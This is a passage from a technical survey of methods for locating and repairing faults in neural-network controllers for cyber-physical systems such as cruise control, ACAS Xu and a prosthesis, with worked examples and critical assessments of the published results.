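where the sum runs over all the inputs to that neuron, y is the neuron's output and a is the control action. Suppose three inputs contribute 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 to a neuron. The first weight's share is 0.6. If the action changes by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's output, the weight's forward impact is 0.3.

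### Ranking weights over a whole run

SpectAcle locates faults in controllers by combining the forward impact with the counting method from software fault localisation. It runs a set of tests and analyses every time step of the safe runs. In unsafe runs, it analyses only the steps up to the start of the violation, because the wrong decisions must have come before then. At each step, the k weights with the highest forward impact in each layer count as active. SpectAcle then counts how often each weight was active and inactive in safe and unsafe runs. Unsafe runs contribute fewer steps, so the tool scales their counts up to the length of a full run.

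Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two weights and k = 1. In a safe run of four steps, the first weight has the higher impact three times and the second weight once. Another run violates the requirement at its third step, and the second weight has the higher impact in all three steps. Scaling by 4/3 turns this count into 4. One of the formulas they tried, the Jaccard score, is

(active in unsafe runs) / (active in unsafe runs + inactive in unsafe runs + active in safe runs).

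The second weight scores 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 and the first scores 0/(0 + 4 + 3) = 0, so the second is the one suspected of being faulty.

A refined version gives more importance to the steps just before the violation, rising from 0.08 at the start of the run to 1 when the violation begins. This version did better in 63 per cent of the comparisons and worse in 32 per cent.

The score only measures an association. Weights that dominate when the car brakes will be active in dangerous runs even if their values are correct, because dangerous runs involve braking.

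To test SpectAcle, Lyu and colleagues took controllers that passed all 100 tests and altered between one and five weights, producing 6,067 faulty controllers. They varied the length of the list of suspects from zero to 20 per cent of the weights and averaged the share of the altered weights that the list contained. A random list would contain 10 per cent of the altered weights on average. With its best settings, SpectAcle's list contained between 15 and 61 per cent, depending on the system and requirement.

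That is clearly better than chance, but most of the listed weights were unaltered. For controllers with 200 weights or more, the unaltered share was between 90 and 97 per cent. Some of these false positives are unavoidable, since a list of 40 weights must be mostly wrong when only three are faulty. Even a perfect ranking would have given an unaltered share of between 73 and 91 per cent.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, ranked neurons instead of weights. Their tool, Tactical, counts a neuron as active in a run if its output follows a certain pattern over time. They tried eight patterns, such as staying above a threshold for a set time or falling steadily. The most useful was a rise of more than a set amount within 1.5 seconds. With this pattern, Tactical found 10 to 30 per cent of the altered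 neurons by the measure used for SpectAcle, and for one steam-condenser controller it did no better than chance.

The best formula for scoring suspicion also differed between the two studies. Tarantula, which compares how often a component is active in failing and in passing tests, was the best of the formulas tried for Tactical and the worst of those tried for SpectAcle. Tactical ranks neurons and counts whole runs, while SpectAcle ranks weights and counts time steps, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to choose a formula for a new method without testing the options.

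### How ContrRep searches for new values

ContrRep takes as input the list of suspicious weights, an STL requirement, a simulator and a set of tests, some of which the controller fails. A candidate repair is a list of new values for the suspicious weights, and all other weights stay the same.

Each weight's new value must lie between half and double its old one. In an example from the conference slides by Lyu and colleagues, the suspicious weights are −1 and 2. The first can take any value from −2 to −0.5 and the second any value from 1 to 4, so one candidate is (−1.2, 2.3). This rule keeps the changes moderate, but it also means that a weight can't change sign and a weight of zero can't change at all.

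The fitness of a candidate is the share of tests that it passes:

fitness = number of tests passed / number of all tests.

The slides also show how this works on eight tests, of which the original controller passes four. The candidate repairs two of the failing tests and breaks one of the passing tests, so its fitness is 5/8. The search therefore prefers it to the original, although it has caused a regression. In the broken test, the robustness score fell from 8 to −4, but the fitness would be the same if it had only fallen to −0.1. (A later section covers methods that forbid regressions outright.)

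ContrRep maximises the fitness with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates. The algorithm usually takes one candidate and adds a fraction of the difference between two others. If the three candidates have the values 1.0, 1.6 and 1.2 for some weight and the fraction is 0.5, the result is 1.0 + 0.5·(1.6 − 1.2) = 1.2. The algorithm mixes such values into an existing candidate and keeps the new version if it is at least as fit as the old one. Like most falsifiers, it needs no derivatives. Lyu and colleagues chose it because it had worked in Arachne, and they expect other population-based algorithms to work too.

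The cost is high because every candidate has to drive the simulated system through every test. Lyu and colleagues used five candidates for each suspicious weight. With ten suspicious weights, this gives

50 candidates × 50 generations × 100 tests = 250,000 simulations.

With 14 suspicious weights, the number rises to 350,000. In the SpectAcle experiments, running 100 tests took 312 seconds on average, and at that rate 250,000 simulations would take about nine days. The computations for locating the faults added only about four minutes.

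### Skipping tests to save time

A faster version of ContrRep estimates the fitness without running every test. It assumes that a failing test is harder to repair the further its original robustness score is below zero, and that a passing test is harder to break the further its score is above zero.

The fast version goes through the failing tests first, starting with the one closest to zero and working downwards. At the first test that still fails, it stops and counts the remaining failing tests as failures. It then works upwards through the passing tests, again starting closest to zero, until it reaches one that still passes, and counts the rest as passes.

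This example applies the shortcut to three candidate repairs on five invented tests. The numbers are robustness scores, and brackets mark scores for tests the shortcut skips.

| Test | Original | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 |
| B | −3 | −1 | (1) | 0.5 |
| C | −8 | (−6) | (2) | −2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 6 | (5) | (5) | (−3) |
| Estimated passes | | 3 | 2 | 4 |
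| Actual passes | | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For candidate 1, the estimate is right and saves two simulations. Candidate 2 repairs the two hardest tests, but the shortcut never runs them because test A still fails by a small margin. Candidate 3 breaks test E, which the shortcut misses because test D still passes. The shortcut therefore ranks candidate 2, the best candidate, last and candidate 3 first despite its regression.

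Such misjudgements are plausible in practice because two runs with the same score may need different corrections. For example, the car may brake too late in one run and creep forward in slow traffic in the other. In the cruise-control requirement, the score also mixes distances with speeds, so it is a poor measure of difficulty.

According to the table in Lyu and colleagues' paper, the full version ran between 1.8 and 6.3 times as many tests as the fast one. This saving is smaller than the order of magnitude they report for seven of twelve cases. That figure seems to come from the exponent in the table, which drops from 5 to 4 when, for instance, the number of tests falls from 250,000 to 84,564.

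In one case, the second cruise controller with ten suspicious weights, the fast version even produced slightly better repairs than the full search. Lyu and colleagues found that the full search had settled on candidates that repaired very hard tests but not the easy ones, and then failed to improve those candidates. The fast version gives such candidates a low fitness, as it does with candidate 2 above, and favours those that repair the easiest tests first, which were better starting points for this controller.

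### Results on deliberately damaged controllers

The experiments used two controllers for cruise control and two for engine fuel control. All four initially passed all 100 of their tests. Lyu and colleagues then picked ten weights in each and gave them random values between the smallest and largest weight in the network. They redrew these values until each controller passed fewer than 60 tests.

They gave ContrRep the ten damaged weights directly instead of using a fault localisation tool to find them. In some searches they added two or four sound weights to imitate the errors such a tool would make. They repeated each search ten times. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed, first for the full version and then for the fast one.

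| Controller | Before repair | 10 damaged weights | Plus 2 sound weights | Plus 4 sound weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 20 | 80.6 / 77.3 | 83.8 / 77.9 | 91.5 / 81.5 |
| Cruise control 2 | 24 | 80.5 / 83.3 | 81.4 / 79.7 | 73.2 / 73.0 |
| Fuel control 1 | 52 | 71.6 / 71.3 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 82.6 / 66.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 35 | 72.9 / 50.7 | 43.8 / 43.0 | 59.6 / 57.4 |

Every average is higher than before the repair, but none reaches 100 per cent, even though ContrRep was given the exact location of the damage. The limits on the new values may partly explain this. If the damage turned a weight of 0.8 into −0.3, the search could only reach values between −0.6 and −0.15, so it could not restore the original controller and had to make up for the damage with the other weights.

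For the first controller of each type, adding sound weights to the list improved the full version's results. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the larger population, since each extra weight adds five candidates. The extra weights may also have given the search more ways to compensate for the damage. The experiment changed the population size and the number of weights together, so their effects can't be separated.

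The next table shows how the full version affected individual tests. Each cell gives the percentages for 10, 12 and 14 suspicious weights.

| Controller | Formerly failing tests repaired (%) | Formerly passing tests broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 75.9 / 79.6 / 89.4 | 0.7 / 0 / 0 |
| Cruise control 2 | 74.3 / 75.8 / 65.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Fuel control 1 | 47.0 / 62.5 / 67.5 | 5.8 / 7.7 / 2.3 |
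| Fuel control 2 | 66.8 / 32.3 / 36.9 | 15.9 / 34.9 / 36.0 |

For the second fuel controller with 12 suspicious weights, ContrRep repaired about 21 tests and broke about 12, losing a third of the behaviour that used to be safe. The pass rate rose by only 9 points. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their slides that ContrRep keeps the originally correct tests correct. In the paper, they acknowledge that these regressions could be a problem in some applications and leave a version that avoids them to future work.

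The highest figure, 36 per cent, is doubtful. With 14 suspicious weights, the percentages for the second fuel controller imply that it passed about 46 tests after the repair, but the paper gives an average of 59.6, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The 34.9 per cent for 12 weights is consistent with the rest.

The fast version broke no tests for cruise control. For the first fuel controller with 14 suspicious weights, it broke 20.4 per cent, while the full version broke 2.3 per cent. For the second fuel controller, it broke fewer tests than the full version but also repaired fewer.

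The good result for cruise control is weaker than it looks. The damaged controllers passed only 20 and 24 tests, so a repair had few passing tests to break. Those tests were probably also easy, because a controller with ten random weights could still pass them. A repair could break much more in a controller that engineers would want to fix. The six in the AutoRepair experiments, for example, were safe in 82 to 98 per cent of their runs.

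Each controller also had only one damaged version, so the ten repetitions show how much the results vary by chance in the search, but not how they would vary with other faults. At most 4 of the 14 suspicious weights were sound, whereas the great majority of weights on SpectAcle's lists were sound. ContrRep might do much worse with a realistic list, which would either omit some of the faults or contain many more weights.

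### Repairs based on actual fault localisation

The SpectAcle paper also used the tool's own lists for repair. Lyu and colleagues took 12 controllers, each with one, three or five altered weights, and ran ContrRep on the weights that SpectAcle had flagged. After repair, eleven controllers passed all their tests, and the other went from passing 53 per cent to passing 82 per cent. But Lyu and colleagues had run many versions of SpectAcle on each controller and picked the shortest list that contained every altered weight, which an engineer can't do without knowing where the faults are.

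Tactical provides the only evidence on faults that nobody planted. Lyu and colleagues trained controllers with different algorithms and network sizes until they had six that failed some of their tests, with pass rates between 53 and 89 per cent. ContrRep then searched for new values for all the weights of the neurons that Tactical had flagged, and all six repaired controllers passed every test. The repairs therefore broke none of the tests that had passed before, a much better result than on the damaged fuel controllers.

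This evidence supports the claim that changing part of a network can be enough to repair it, even when its faults come from ordinary training. It is less informative about fault localisation, because neither study repaired a random selection of weights to test whether the ranking helped.

In all these experiments, the pass rate after repair was measured on the same tests that guided the search. ContrRep compares about 2,500 candidates in a typical search and returns the one that does best on those tests, so that candidate's pass rate is likely to be higher on them than on new tests. AutoRepair's evaluation included 1,000 separate test inputs, but none of the three studies with ContrRep reports such a check. Rare failures could also easily go unnoticed with only 100 tests.

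## Repairs with a proof about the network

ContrRep evaluates a repair by testing the simulated system, while another group of methods works on the network alone. Engineers specify a set of inputs and the outputs the network may produce for them, and these methods compute weights that provably satisfy this input-output condition. For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, one such condition is that the network must advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

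### A repair with one weight

For example, a controller with one input x might output the action 2·ReLU(x). ReLU returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron is "on" for positive inputs and "off" for the rest. At x = 1 the action is 2, but the safety requirement is that it not exceed 1.5 there. If the weight 2 is replaced by a variable w, the action at x = 1 is w, so the requirement becomes w ≤ 1.5. The smallest change that meets it lowers the weight from 2 to 1.5, which gives the repaired controller 1.5·ReLU(x).

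The repair also lowers the action at x = 3 from 6 to 4.5, although nobody had found a fault there. If the plant needs an action of at least 5 at x = 3, the repair has caused a regression. Engineers who know this can add a second condition, 3w ≥ 5. But then w would have to be at most 1.5 and at least 1.67, which is impossible. In a larger network, changing other weights might satisfy both conditions.

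The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes. For example, the controller 2·ReLU(x) can be written as 2·ReLU(v·x) with v = 1. Lowering the outer weight from 2 to 1.5 turns it into 1.5·ReLU(x). Lowering v from 1 to 0.75 has the same effect, but the weight change is half as large.

### Provable Repair

In a network with several layers, a weight determines how strongly a neuron responds and helps determine which inputs turn on that neuron and later ones. The formula that links the weight to the output therefore changes whenever one of these neurons switches on or off. Repairing even one layer exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can increase very rapidly as the network grows.

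Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and only decides which neurons are on for a given input (the activation pattern). The second copy computes the output, and each of its neurons is on exactly when its counterpart in the first copy is on. The repair changes one layer of the second copy. Since this cannot switch any neuron, the output depends linearly on the changes:

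N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ.

Here N is the original network, N′ is the repaired one and Δ is the list of weight changes. J(x) contains the rate at which the output at x changes with each weight. The formula is exact for weight changes of any size.

Each condition on the output at some x thus becomes a linear inequality in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies these inequalities is a linear program, which commercial solvers handle well. The solver either returns the smallest change or proves that no change to this layer of the second copy is enough. Engineers can measure a change by the total size of the weight changes or by the size of the largest one.

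Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden neurons. Its output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. They require the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Write Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the changes to the input weights of the second and third neurons, and Δ₄ for the change to the third neuron's constant term. Then

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5·Δ₂,

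N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5·Δ₂ + 1.5·Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The first output requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. That lowers the second output by 0.9, so Δ₃ has to compensate. The solution with the smallest sum is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

The repair makes the network's output discontinuous. The first copy still switches the third neuron on at x = 1, but the neuron's new weight makes its value there nonzero, so the output jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it. Majd, Clark and colleagues reject the method for robot control because of such jumps (*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, 2023). Near such a jump, even slight sensor noise could flip a steering command back and forth. The objection matters less for ACAS Xu, whose advice already switches between five options.

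The conditions so far apply to single inputs. To cover infinitely many inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur use the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within a region, all inputs share one activation pattern and the output is a linear function of the input, so if the outputs at the corners lie in the allowed range, all the outputs in between do too. The method therefore cuts the given set of inputs along the borders of the linear regions, collects the corners of the pieces and solves the linear program for those points. In the example, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 has four such points, namely 0.5, 1.5 and x = 1 twice, because x = 1 is a corner of two regions. The borders stay in place during the repair because they depend only on the first copy.

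The corner method requires piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLUs, while repairing single points also works with smooth ones. The main obstacle for the corner method is the number of linear regions, which grows rapidly with the number of inputs. For networks the size of ACAS Xu's, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions only on two-dimensional slices of the input space.

### Drawdown and the ACAS Xu results

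Sotoudeh and Thakur measure what a repair breaks by its drawdown, which is the network's accuracy before the repair minus its accuracy afterwards, on inputs unlike those the repair was for. If a network gets 96 of 100 such inputs right before the repair and 93 afterwards, the drawdown is 3 percentage points. Like an overall success rate, this net figure can hide regressions. But if the original network got every input in the set right, the drawdown is exactly the share of inputs that the repair broke.

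Sotoudeh and Thakur chose such a set for their ACAS Xu experiment. They repaired one of the system's 45 networks, which has 13,350 parameters and violates a published safety requirement known as property 8. The property covers a region of the five-dimensional input space and allows either of two advisories. The method cannot handle five-dimensional regions or requirements that allow alternatives, so they picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations and, at each corner, required whichever of the two advisories the network already ranked higher.

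The slices had more than 150,000 corners, and the repair took 21.2 seconds. It changed only the last layer, because the solver found that changing any other single layer would not be enough. The repaired network stayed correct on all 5,466 sampled inputs that the original had handled correctly. It also corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 inputs, which had violated the property but were not part of the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning, which continues the original training on the inputs to be repaired. Fine-tuning made the network wrong on 650 of the 5,466 inputs it had handled correctly, and had not finished after 78 minutes.

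The speed and the zero drawdown are impressive, but the proof covers very little. Ten flat slices have no volume in a five-dimensional region, and the 290 remaining errors show that the network still violates property 8. The drawdown was measured on a sample, so it proves nothing about other inputs. Even if the 5,466 inputs were independent draws, the result would be compatible with a regression in about one input in 1,800.

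Drawdown was also higher in the experiments with image classifiers. One network with 727,626 parameters misclassified most of a set of 752 difficult photographs. Correcting all of them took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 or more for fine-tuning. The 5.3 points were for the layer with the lowest drawdown, and repairs to early layers could lower accuracy much more. Making the smallest weight change seems to limit drawdown but doesn't prevent it.

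### Local patches

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, argue that changing weights is the wrong approach, because a single weight can affect the output for every input. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network alone and adds the output of a small second network, the patch, which is zero almost everywhere. It builds the patch in four steps:

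1. Find the linear region A that contains the faulty input.
2. Solve a linear program for the smallest correction p(x), itself a linear function, that makes the output acceptable everywhere in A.
3. Build a function g(x) out of ReLUs that equals 1 in A and falls to 0 within a short distance outside it.
4. Combine the two into the patch h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K), where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction.

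Inside A, g is 1, so K cancels out and the patch equals p(x). Where g is 0, K outweighs p(x) in both terms, so the patch is zero.

In Fu and Li's example, the network's output is ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and it must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9), the output is 2.6. The repair adds −½x₁ − ½x₂ to the output in the region containing that point, which lowers the output to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and from 3 to exactly 2 at the corner (1, 1).

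The repaired network's output has no jumps, though it can change very steeply at the edge of the patch. Fu and Li prove that if the edge is steep enough, linear regions that don't touch A keep exactly the same outputs. Regions that touch A still meet the condition if they met it before the repair. This guarantee holds for all inputs, whereas drawdown is measured only on a sample.

But a linear region can be large. In the one-weight controller, all positive x belong to the same region, so a patch made for x = 1 would generally change the action at x = 3 as well.

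Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Provable Repair on a simplified version of ACAS Xu that has three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and about 3,000 parameters. The network violated its condition in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired them all in 2.5 seconds, and the network's accuracy on its training data fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent. Provable Repair took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent on listing corners, and accuracy fell to 85.6 per cent. Fu and Li also checked 79 regions that had satisfied the mirror-image condition, with the intruder on the other side, before the repair. REASSURE broke none of them. Provable Repair broke 4 to 8 per cent when it repaired between 10 and 50 of the faulty regions, and none when it repaired all 87.

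Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network had. A bigger network with thousands of faulty regions would need correspondingly more patches. Another problem for controllers is that formerly safe runs may pass through a patched region, which a later section discusses.

### Mixed-integer repair of a prosthesis controller

Majd and colleagues keep the original architecture and let the repair switch neurons on and off. Their method, NNRepLayer, works on a list of sample inputs. For every sample, each neuron from the repaired layer onwards gets a variable φ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If z is the neuron's input, known to lie between a negative bound L and a positive bound U, then its output h has to satisfy

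h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − L·(1 − φ) and h ≤ U·φ.

The second and third inequalities force h to equal z when φ = 1, and the first and fourth force h to be zero when φ = 0. The solver chooses the values of φ together with the new weights of one layer, so that the output meets the condition at every sample. It minimizes the sum of the training error and the largest single weight change. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is much harder to solve than a linear program. Repairing the weights leading into a last hidden layer of 32 neurons with 150 samples already requires 4,800 on-off variables.

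The test case was a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Its network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and receives the last ten readings of the angles and angular velocities of the upper and lower leg. It outputs an ankle angle, which a conventional controller then tracks. Majd and colleagues trained the network to imitate the recorded walking of a healthy person, then imposed three conditions, each in a separate repair. The first limits the ankle angle. The second limits how much the angle may change from one step to the next, and for this repair the network also receives its own previous outputs. The third forbids a combination of thigh and ankle angles of the kind a doctor might consider harmful to a patient's joints.

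They used 150 samples for each repair and 2,000 others for testing. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions, and the figures in brackets are for retraining from scratch on hand-corrected data.

| Condition | Time (s) | Violating test samples repaired (%) | Safe test samples broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle limit | 233 (127) | 99 (98) | 0.09 (0.65) |
| Rate limit | 112 (101) | 98 (98) | 0.19 (0.28) |
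| Forbidden posture | 480 (180) | 93 (76) | 0.11 (0.12) |

For the two limits, the method has only a small advantage over retraining. An engineer could also enforce both limits for every possible input by clipping the network's output instead of repairing the network. The forbidden posture is a more convincing case, because the method has to determine which side of the forbidden range the ankle should pass on. REASSURE could not handle this condition, and under the rate limit it made 85 per cent of the safe samples unsafe.

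The person who had supplied the training data then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, using an adapter that fits around a healthy leg. The repaired networks kept the commanded angle and its rate of change within their limits. Tests on real hardware are rare, though this one had only one participant, who was able-bodied.

Computing time rises steeply with the size of the network. With 256 neurons per hidden layer and 1,000 samples, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution found by then, which met the rate limit. In a network with 64 neurons per layer, they also tried changing just ten neurons of a layer. One selection came close to the quality of a full repair and took 30 minutes instead of six hours, but some others allowed no repair. This fits the claim behind ContrRep that changing a small part of a network can be enough, but it also shows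 that the choice of part can matter. The good selection seems to have come from a full repair that penalised the number of changes, so it isn't clear how an engineer would find it quickly.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the samples in the repair. What happens at other inputs is an empirical matter, as the 93 per cent in the table shows. (A later section reports how the method performed when a verifier checked entire runs.)

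### Alternating between verification and repair

Adding a verifier can extend the guarantee from the samples to a whole set of inputs. The verifier looks for a counterexample, the repair method removes it, and the two alternate until the verifier proves that none is left. Majd and colleagues propose such a loop for NNRepLayer but report no experiment with it.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, built one around ordinary training. They score each output much as STL scores a run, so that a negative score means a violation. A general-purpose optimiser searches for the inputs with the lowest scores. Training then resumes from the old weights with the loss

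original loss + Σ μᵢ·max(0, −cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the score at the i-th counterexample. A counterexample adds a penalty until its score is no longer negative. Its weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles each time a round of training fails to remove it. SpecRepair calls the slow verifier only when the fast search finds nothing more, so it typically needs the verifier just once.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and safety properties. The networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. SpecRepair produced a proven repair in 28 cases, exceeded the three-hour limit in six and ended with an inconclusive verifier result in two. The median time was 573 seconds. In the median case, the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on 99.5 per cent of sampled inputs. A rival tool, nRepair, solved 29 cases in a median of 10 seconds, but its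 repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on only 87.6 per cent of inputs.

These proofs cover full five-dimensional regions, far more than the ten slices in the Provable Repair experiment. However, all 28 successes concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. SpecRepair failed in all three cases with other properties. In one of them, it ran out of time on the same network and property (property 8) that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired on slices.

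In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues (2021) compute the exact regions of unsafe inputs and choose training examples that represent them. A search for the worst counterexample returns only one input at a time, and examples from random attacks may miss some kinds of unsafe behaviour. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a network for aircraft collision avoidance and to a simulated rocket lander, where they built the repair into the reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that it repaired every instance with negligible loss of performance. Finding the exact regions takes a lot of computation, and they also contribute a search method that runs five times faster and needs half the memory.

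### Whether the loop ends

Each round of such a loop could uncover a new counterexample, so the loop might never stop. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when it must stop. The paper treats repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the set. Each round solves the problem for the finite list of counterexamples found so far. If the loop stops, its result also solves the full problem and is optimal at least among similar weights.

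They show with a one-parameter model that the choice of counterexamples can determine whether the repair loop ends. The model's output is θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. The loop starts with θ = 0, which fails for every positive x, and each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample. A verifier that always returns the worst counterexample gives x = 1, so the first repair sets θ = 1 and the loop ends. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it, in which case θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

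Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models whose inputs lie in a bounded region with flat sides, provided the loop uses worst counterexamples. The worst counterexample is always a corner of the region, and there are only finitely many corners. A similar argument works for a single ReLU neuron whose inputs lie in a box. They also construct a case in which the loop runs forever for a neural network with an unbounded set of inputs. They could not settle the case that matters most in practice, a neural network with a bounded set of inputs. In that case, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change.

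The theoretical weakness of accepting any counterexample caused no visible trouble in the experiments. On the ACAS Xu networks and a network that recognises handwritten digits, using the worst counterexamples more often led to fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the verifier that stopped early was usually faster overall. The time limit is probably a more serious concern for an engineer, since a loop that is certain to end can still take too long to be useful. SpecRepair ran out of time in six cases.

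### Networks with many inputs

Methods that check the corners of an input box scale poorly with the number of inputs. A box has 32 corners in the five dimensions of ACAS Xu, but about a trillion in the 40 dimensions of the prosthesis network. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to Provable Repair, its successor APRNN, and REASSURE in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. The objection does not fully apply to REASSURE, since Fu and Li also give a version of their linear program that avoids listing the corners.

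Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, trains a small patch network for each box of inputs that needs repair. A verifier computes an upper bound on how badly any input in the box could violate the condition, and training lowers this bound. A bound of zero proves that the condition holds for the entire box. If training stalls, PatchPro halves the box along the input dimension that contributes most to the bound and treats the halves separately, which tightens the bounds. Chi and colleagues report proven repairs in every case they tested on several image datasets.

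PatchPro is designed for image classifiers, where the condition is that small disturbances to the input must not change the label. A component outside the network identifies which box an input belongs to and activates the matching patch. For inputs outside all the boxes, PatchPro uses a heuristic to choose patches, as an attempt to extend the repair. That may be sensible for images, but in a controller it would change actions, without any proof, in states that nobody wanted to repair. Work on provable repair has also continued outside control, for example in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

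### From safe actions to safe runs

All these proofs concern the network's output for a given input. They don't show that the closed loop is safe, as the one-weight controller illustrates. Suppose the plant's next state is x + a, where x is the current state and a is the controller's action, and every state above 10 is unsafe. Starting from 1, the original controller 2·ReLU(x) takes the plant to 3, 9 and 27. The repaired controller 1.5·ReLU(x) provably meets the condition at x = 1, but it takes the plant to 2.5, 6.25 and about 15.6, so the plant still becomes unsafe at the third step.

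A different condition, that 0 ≤ a ≤ 10 − x for every state x from 0 to 10, would guarantee safety. If the network meets it, every state in that range leads to another state in the range, so a proof about single actions also covers runs of any length that start there. The condition came from the plant's equation, and nobody could have found it from the network alone.

This condition is also harder to meet. The action has to be zero at x = 10, so a controller with a single weight would need a weight of zero and would do nothing. With a second neuron, the controller 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 10/3) meets the condition. It matches the original up to x = 10/3 and outputs a smaller action than the original above that. It takes the plant from 1 to 3, then 9, then 10, where the plant stays.

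Such a condition is much harder to derive for a real plant. For cruise control, engineers would have to determine which accelerations always leave the car able to keep its distance. That depends on both cars' speeds, the brakes and the hardest braking they expect from the car ahead. If they overestimate the brakes, they will prove the wrong condition. The condition also has to hold in every state of the safe set, so a guarantee for 150 samples or ten slices is not enough. A loop that ends with a successful verification could provide a guarantee for the whole set. A condition on single actions may also be stricter than safety requires, because a later action can make up for an earlier one.

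The experiments in this section did not derive their conditions in this way. The ACAS Xu properties describe sensible advice for particular encounters, but a proof that a network satisfies them does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. Even the angle limit for the prosthesis applies only to the network's command. Majd and colleagues point out that the wearer can also push the ankle mechanism into its mechanical stops, and no change to the network's weights can prevent that.

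## Guidance from requirements and domain knowledge

Engineers seldom know the exact equations of a car or an engine, but they have requirements, approximate physical models and traffic laws. They can use this knowledge to choose between controllers, design the reward for retraining, restrict what a network can learn, or write new driving rules. If the knowledge is wrong or incomplete, the repair will be too, and the flaw is hard to notice when engineers test the repair against the same requirements that guided it.

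### Describing a state by its requirements

The state of a car under cruise control can be described by its sensor readings, such as distance and speed, or by a list of scores for how well the car meets each of its requirements. *SIEGE* (2023), which presents a framework that combines several neural controllers, calls this list the semantics of the state. In its example, the car has to keep a safe distance and, whenever the distance is safe, stay close to the speed the driver has set. If the semantics is (15, −7), the distance score is 15 and the speed score is −7, so the car has distance to spare but its speed is too far from the set speed.

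The signs of these scores mean the same as in an STL robustness score, but each score describes a single moment rather than a whole run. SIEGE's developers designed the formulas by hand for each system.

Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) use "semantic" differently in *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their semantic values are quantities that describe a state, such as relative speed, angle and distance, selected using causal graphs computed from driving data. These values summarise the situation but do not indicate whether it is acceptable. A gap of 30 metres is ample in a traffic jam but dangerous on a motorway, whereas a negative distance score means the car is too close in either case.

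### How SIEGE builds its model

SIEGE responds to the difficulty single neural controllers have in balancing multiple requirements. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared neural controllers with traditional ones and found that the neural controllers failed to balance the requirements in several cases. In the SIEGE study, individual controllers trained with a reward that weighted every requirement equally and heavily penalised any violation also failed to handle all the requirements well.

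They therefore trained several controllers for each system, using different rewards and learning algorithms so that the controllers would behave differently. *AI CPS Construction*, a page on the project's website, names four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, A2C and SAC) and explains that the developers used only the controllers that performed competitively. SIEGE then builds a simplified model of the closed loop from simulations:

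1. Run the system many times with each controller, and record the states, the actions and what followed.
2. Replace each state with its vector of requirement scores, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.
3. Divide the range of each score into segments, so that states with similar scores form a group. Group similar actions in the same way.
4. Record which group of states follows when the system is in a given group and the controller takes an action of a given kind.

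The result is called an abstract model. Given a small distance margin and gentle braking, for example, the model can predict the distance and speed scores at the next step.

Larger groups make the model smaller but less precise, because all the states in a group share the same scores. The developers set tolerances of 0.05 and 0.2, presumably for the average and the largest resulting error, although the project's website assigns them the other way round. They also limit the length of a segment, so that a state with an extreme violation isn't grouped with milder ones. A program goes through a list of settings and keeps the first that produces a model both small and precise enough.

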